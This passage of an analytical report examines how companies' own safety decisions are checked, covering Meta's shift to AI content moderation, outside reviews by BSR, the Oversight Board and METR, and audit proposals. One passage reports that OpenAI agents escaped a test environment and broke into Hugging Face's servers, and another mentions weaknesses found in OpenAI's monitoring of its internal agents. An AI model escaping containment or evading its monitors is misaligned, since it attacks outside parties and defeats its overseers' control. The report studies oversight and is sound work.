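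Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote to staff that the aim was to "simplify decision-making".

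None of this shows that teams answered the questionnaire dishonestly or that a harmful feature got through because of it. To find out, Meta would need to compare the old and new processes on the same projects, for instance by having people assess a random sample without seeing the system's decision.

Legal exposure seems to have limited the change in some places. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act applies. If the new process is worse at finding risks, more of the resulting harm would fall on users outside the EU.

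### Replacing moderators with AI

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its moderators. It said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company would let AI take the lead only after the new systems had consistently beaten its existing ones in all its tests. People would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

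The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests people used to handle, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also gives the figure of half. The article's title goes further than the plan The Decoder describes, which was to automate over 90% of reviews for some types of content, not to replace 90% of reviewers.

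In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports these complaints and Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The Decoder had reported the same two figures earlier in the year.

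Both the employees and the company could be right. Suppose that human moderators make mistakes equally often in every language, and that the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes on nine-tenths of posts but 50% more on the other tenth, which are in less well-served languages. Total mistakes then fall by 13%, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87. People who write in those languages would see moderation get much worse while the company truthfully reported an improvement. The employees' account is limited evidence, since they were anonymous and may have worried about their jobs, but an overall average can't show that they were wrong about particular languages. To settle the question, Meta would have to publish error rates for each language, which would allow the kind of comparison that outsiders made of its Arabic and Hebrew moderation.

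Even those rates could miss mistakes that the models learned from people. Meta compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and the models were trained partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

The company's routine statistics have similar problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Most content is never removed, so this figure can be tiny even if a large share of removals are wrong. For instance, if Meta removed 0.5% of all content, including 0.1% removed wrongly, one removal in five would be a mistake.

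In the same reports, nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label content and organised their work. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models remove violations and count those that remain, both may miss the same posts. At the New Mexico trial, the expert witness Nathaniel Lubin testified that Meta's enforcement reports measure its own ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are.

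The trial also produced evidence of what can happen without human review. Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in the state, because nobody at Meta had looked at them. He said most of the company's reports were "junk tips". Talley works for the department that sued Meta, but the judge accepted that the company's practices wasted investigators' time. The automated reports may have cost Meta less, but they made extra work for the police and courts.

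The evidence that saving money drove the decision is indirect, though the incentive is obvious. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the systems do better work. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a wider plan, which Reuters reconstructed from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Meta considered cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI, then dropped the most aggressive part when the technology fell short. This shows that Meta wanted to employ fewer people across the company, and that poor results could change its plans.

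Outsiders could test whether quality or cost is Meta's main reason for replacing human moderators with AI by watching where the change happens first. If it is quality, Meta should keep human moderators longest in the languages where AI does worst. If it is cost, Meta should replace them soonest where it can save the most, even if the AI there is mediocre. Meta has the data to settle this, since it knows its staffing and error rates for each language.

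### Why failures leave more records

Public records are a poor sample of a company's decisions. Users have nothing to complain about when a review stops a bad launch, and journalists and courts have no reason to request the paperwork when a review correctly approves a good one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and early May 2025, but in its long account it explains only the launch that went wrong. Its testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out well, or the company may have withheld versions that outsiders never heard about.

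If only failed launches leave public records, those records can exaggerate how often a company overrules its testers and still not show how risky that is. Suppose a company launches 100 updates and overrules uneasy testers on 20 of them. Two of those 20 go badly, and so does one of the other 80. Outsiders see three failures, two of them after the company overruled its testers, and might conclude that it usually ignores them, when it does so a fifth of the time. They also can't work out that overruling the testers made failure eight times as likely (10% against 1.25%), because that calculation requires data on the 97 launches that went well.

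The same problem makes it hard to test for normalisation of deviance, because a test would require records of launches where reviewers accepted a warning sign and nothing went wrong.

Lawyers also affect the record. A state suing a company looks for the most damaging messages, which Meta complained New Mexico had done. The company tries to keep messages private. A federal judge in California criticised Meta's "shocking" number of requests to seal evidence, according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. The judge also expected to deny most of both sides' requests to limit the evidence at trial.

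Fear of lawsuits can also change what a company's leaders learn. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports evidence from the California trial that Instagram's in-house lawyers removed data from a teen-safety presentation before showing it to the app's chief executive. They did this to reduce his "litigation exposure risk", and he testified that he had not known about the removal. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, except that the lawyers removed the information on purpose. If such editing is common, the absence of a warning from an executive's files is weak evidence that nobody at the company knew of the danger.

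A company chooses what to include in its own account of a failure. OpenAI's account is more believable than most where it admits things that make the company look bad, such as launching despite its testers' unease. It is less reliable about motives, because an honest mistake is the least damaging explanation the company could give.

The New Mexico judgment requires Meta to keep its research library of platform content open, and it gives university oversight boards, instead of Meta, the power to decide which researchers qualify. That should make it easier to study what people post, but the judgment doesn't cover launch reviews. To study those, researchers would need a log of every version a company considered, including the ones it withheld, with the test results, the testers' objections and the final decision. The log would also show whether a team had repeated a failed test until the model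 passed.

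## Outside examinations of companies' own safety decisions

Companies sometimes let outsiders review safety decisions they have already made. The reviewers see some of the internal evidence and reach their own judgement, which readers can compare with the company's. Interviews and company records rarely allow this comparison.

When outside examiners disagree with a company's safety decision, the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, since the examiners may have seen less of the evidence. When they agree, they may share the company's blind spot, just as a test can miss a filter's errors if the same raters labelled the data for both. Companies also usually choose which decisions outsiders can examine.

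### Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

During the fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent examination, and Meta hired BSR, a consultancy that advises businesses on human rights. BSR studied internal data and individual moderation decisions, interviewed staff and affected users, and published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

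BSR found that Meta over-blocked Arabic content more than Hebrew content, measured per user, and under-blocked Hebrew content more. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it detected violations automatically in Arabic and relied mostly on user reports in Hebrew. That would produce a gap in flagging rates even if posts in both languages were equally hostile. BSR's public report doesn't give error rates for each language, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the disparity.

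Staffing made the problem worse because Meta didn't always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the Palestinian dialect. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was likely less accurate on that dialect, partly because it was trained on labels from reviewers who had misunderstood it. Sap and colleagues used tweets to study how raters' biases pass into filters in this way, but BSR inferred the effect from Meta's practices and didn't test it by retraining a classifier.

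In another mistake, an employee of an outsourcing firm copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to Meta's blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is also a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and people searching for news about it couldn't find posts with the hashtag.

BSR distinguished intended from unintended bias. It found no evidence that the teams in charge were hostile to any ethnic or religious group or tried to benefit one side, but it found several cases in which Meta's policies and practices had worse effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of bias need different remedies. But "unintended" can make a choice sound like an accident. Somebody at Meta decided which languages would get a classifier first, and that decision could put Palestinians at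 a disadvantage even if the person who made it disliked no one.

Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It said it would assess six others, and it declined one. A year later, it reported that it had built a Hebrew classifier. But after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wasn't using the classifier on Hebrew comments on Instagram because it had too little data for the classifier to work well.

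The newspaper also reported that Meta's software normally hid comments it rated at least 80% likely to be hostile. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. A surge in real abuse can justify a lower threshold, but if the classifier still misread Palestinian Arabic, the change would have wrongly hidden many more acceptable comments from the people BSR had been concerned about. Meta had fixed part of the problem BSR described, then made a new decision that BSR hadn't reviewed. Poor classifiers in some languages also matter more now that Meta is replacing many of its moderators with AI.

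### Extra review for valuable accounts

Cross-check was a Meta programme that gave posts from selected accounts an extra round of human review before the company removed them. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal revealed how it worked. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for an opinion, which the Board published in December 2022.

The protected accounts included politicians and journalists, as well as business partners who made money for Meta. Meta told the Board that the programme served its human rights commitments, but the Board concluded that Meta had built it more directly around business concerns.

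Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a post under cross-check, and 12 days for accounts in the United States. The post usually stayed up in the meantime. Posts usually get most of their views early, so a violating post could do much of its harm before Meta removed it. In 2019, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and they stayed up for more than a day.

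Extra review is a sensible way to avoid wrongly deleting a journalist's report. But Meta gave this protection partly according to commercial value, so its partners had fewer posts wrongly removed and more harmful posts left up, which harmed the people abused in them. Meta also hadn't tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its ordinary process, so it couldn't show that the delays were justified.

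This is among the clearest cases of organisational bias in content review. A commercial interest affected review through a list of accounts, causing a delay that the Board could measure. In March 2023 Meta said it would carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It refused to label protected accounts publicly, a step that would have let outsiders study how it treated them.

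### METR and Anthropic's "factor of 2"

Reviews of AI developers are newer, and most concern dangerous capabilities rather than unfair treatment. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it assesses the dangers of its own models, including the possibility that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for this in Anthropic's policy is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

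In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

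METR's overall disagreement with Anthropic was limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The criticism seems fair. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out its doubts, which readers most needed because the estimate of 1.97 was so close to the threshold of 2. The omission isn't good evidence of a motive, though. A company has a reason to say that it hasn't reached a warning threshold, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. The writer may only have wanted to keep the sentence short.

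METR had raised a related problem before. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in its original form, then again to cover changes it expected the company to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. So the outside review seems to have led to some changes, but one of METR's main concerns remained.

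### How fast was Anthropic's progress?

METR published a much larger study alongside its November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data. The table gives METR's estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Each estimate compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

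| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark score | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If we treat the interval in the first row as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true rate is above two. An honest analyst could therefore have put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. When the evidence is this uncertain, a company that has to answer yes or no has a lot of freedom to choose the answer that suits it.

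The result also depends on whether the policy counts all acceleration or only AI's share. As Cotra describes it, the policy requires only that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if progress has doubled, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, short of a doubling. The baseline could also inflate the result, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

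Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, concluded from the redacted public version alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it might cross it imminently, and on November 10 it stated in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The company and its examiner therefore reached similar conclusions. METR's work may have contributed, but new internal evidence could have led Anthropic to the same conclusion.

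### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material, and it listed the kinds involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

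Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, the risk of speeding it up is a strong reason to keep some of the evidence from the public. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular one served.

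Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. METR itself is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz also endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let people with no commercial stake read the evidence without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it secret.

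Another worry is that expert judgement can't replace agreed methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody has a settled way to measure it. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules, but METR had to decide for itself how to measure acceleration, and different assumptions moved the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. This is an argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, so that other researchers can try their own methods.

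### Testers with less time

Most outside testers get far less access than METR had at Anthropic. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had only days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Tests have also become more expensive. The head of one testing company said building a realistic hacking test would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

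Less access makes a disparity harder to detect. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of one group's harmless prompts and 10% of another's. If a tester sends 1,000 harmless prompts from each group, chance will typically shift the measured gap by about 1.2 percentage points, so a five-point gap stands out. With only 100 from each, the typical shift is about 3.7 points, and the tester can't be confident that the gap is real. A company could limit testing this way just by setting a short deadline, without interfering with anyone's conclusions.

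Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and so have to "stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to the short deadlines and limited access. The complaints come from people who would benefit from more access, and Axios doesn't say how many testers lost time or at which companies. Rapid release schedules could also shorten tests even if companies don't want to weaken them.

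Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. This had just happened at OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

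OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't publicly specify what each researcher had done.

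Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. They also say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

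The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a written rule while doing what colleagues normally do, especially if the rule is vague or nobody has enforced it. To decide between them, an investigator would need the policy, the messages in question, and a record of what happened to other employees who had shared similar material. The researchers' explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI fired only the people whose disclosures embarrassed it, while OpenAI's would be much more convincing if the researchers' disclosures went well beyond what others had shared.

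METR's report on the break-in was already public, so the dismissals can't have influenced it, but they could affect later investigations. Outside reviewers learn what to ask for by talking to staff, and staff who fear losing their jobs may answer only exactly what they are asked. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

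It is unknown whether the dismissals have made staff less open with outside reviewers. METR could help find out by comparing how much staff tell it in its next investigation with how much they told it in this one, but it may be the only organisation able to do so.

### A proposal for audits

Before these disputes, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a more formal system. Auditors with secure access to confidential information would check leading developers' safety and security claims, and compare the developers' practices with the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. They would examine each company's decision-making as well as its models.

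The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more confidential information and a broader look at the organisation, and Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

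To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties to the companies. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors could publish redacted reports, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full versions.

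METR's work at Anthropic shows why some of these rules would matter. The proposal would let auditors see, among other things, how a company allocates its computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable solution for a small team, but a waiting period would have prevented the problem.

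The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, but it has no separate category for discrimination. A filter that wrongly blocks a dialect could count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor with limited time might easily leave it out. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work or influence if auditing spread. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but companies and the public should also have a say in the standards.

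### Does outside review remove the bias or move it?

A company may control what an examiner sees even if it can't control the examiner's conclusions. Suppose a review has ten planned checks, two of which would reveal serious faults. Dropping one check at random would remove a serious finding one time in five, but a company that can guess where the faults are would remove one every time, and the examiner could honestly report the results of the other nine. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power before METR had reached any conclusion about it, so there is no evidence that it was hiding a bad result. But any company that can narrow a review after it has begun could hide one this way.

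Anthropic has given up some control over the publication of outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal report, and say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that, under the newer arrangement, six METR staff received company hardware and desks, and Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR could therefore state its conclusions more freely, though Anthropic could still remove the evidence for them.

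A company's veto can affect a review even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften criticism they expect the company to block, and the published text wouldn't show this. Removing the veto deals with that problem, but reviewers may still soften criticism to protect their access to companies. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Money is less of a concern in METR's case than in BSR's. Meta hired BSR, but Anthropic didn't pay METR for the November study, though it gave METR free computing credits. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and credits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that relies on a company for data, computing and office space depends on it to some extent,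 even without a fee.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The same ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

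Two months later METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its threshold, so these ties don't prevent all criticism. But the criticism was mild and Anthropic largely agreed with it, so a harsher finding would be a better test. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had redacted evidence or dropped a check, but it couldn't make the company act. The same limit applies to repairs. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

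Good experimental evidence from pollution auditing indicates that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

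The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Chimney emissions are also far easier to measure than whether AI has doubled the speed of research, and rechecking works best when there is a right answer to check against. Measuring a filter's error rates is closer to measuring emissions. An auditor could draw a random sample of blocked posts in each language, have several qualified speakers judge them, and ask a second auditor to repeat part of the work.

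Researchers could use the same approach to measure how much companies gain by choosing what outsiders examine. Examiners would pick some of a company's launch decisions at random, and the company would choose the others they examine. If the examiners disagreed with the company much more often about the random decisions than about the ones it chose, the company had been offering them its best decisions.
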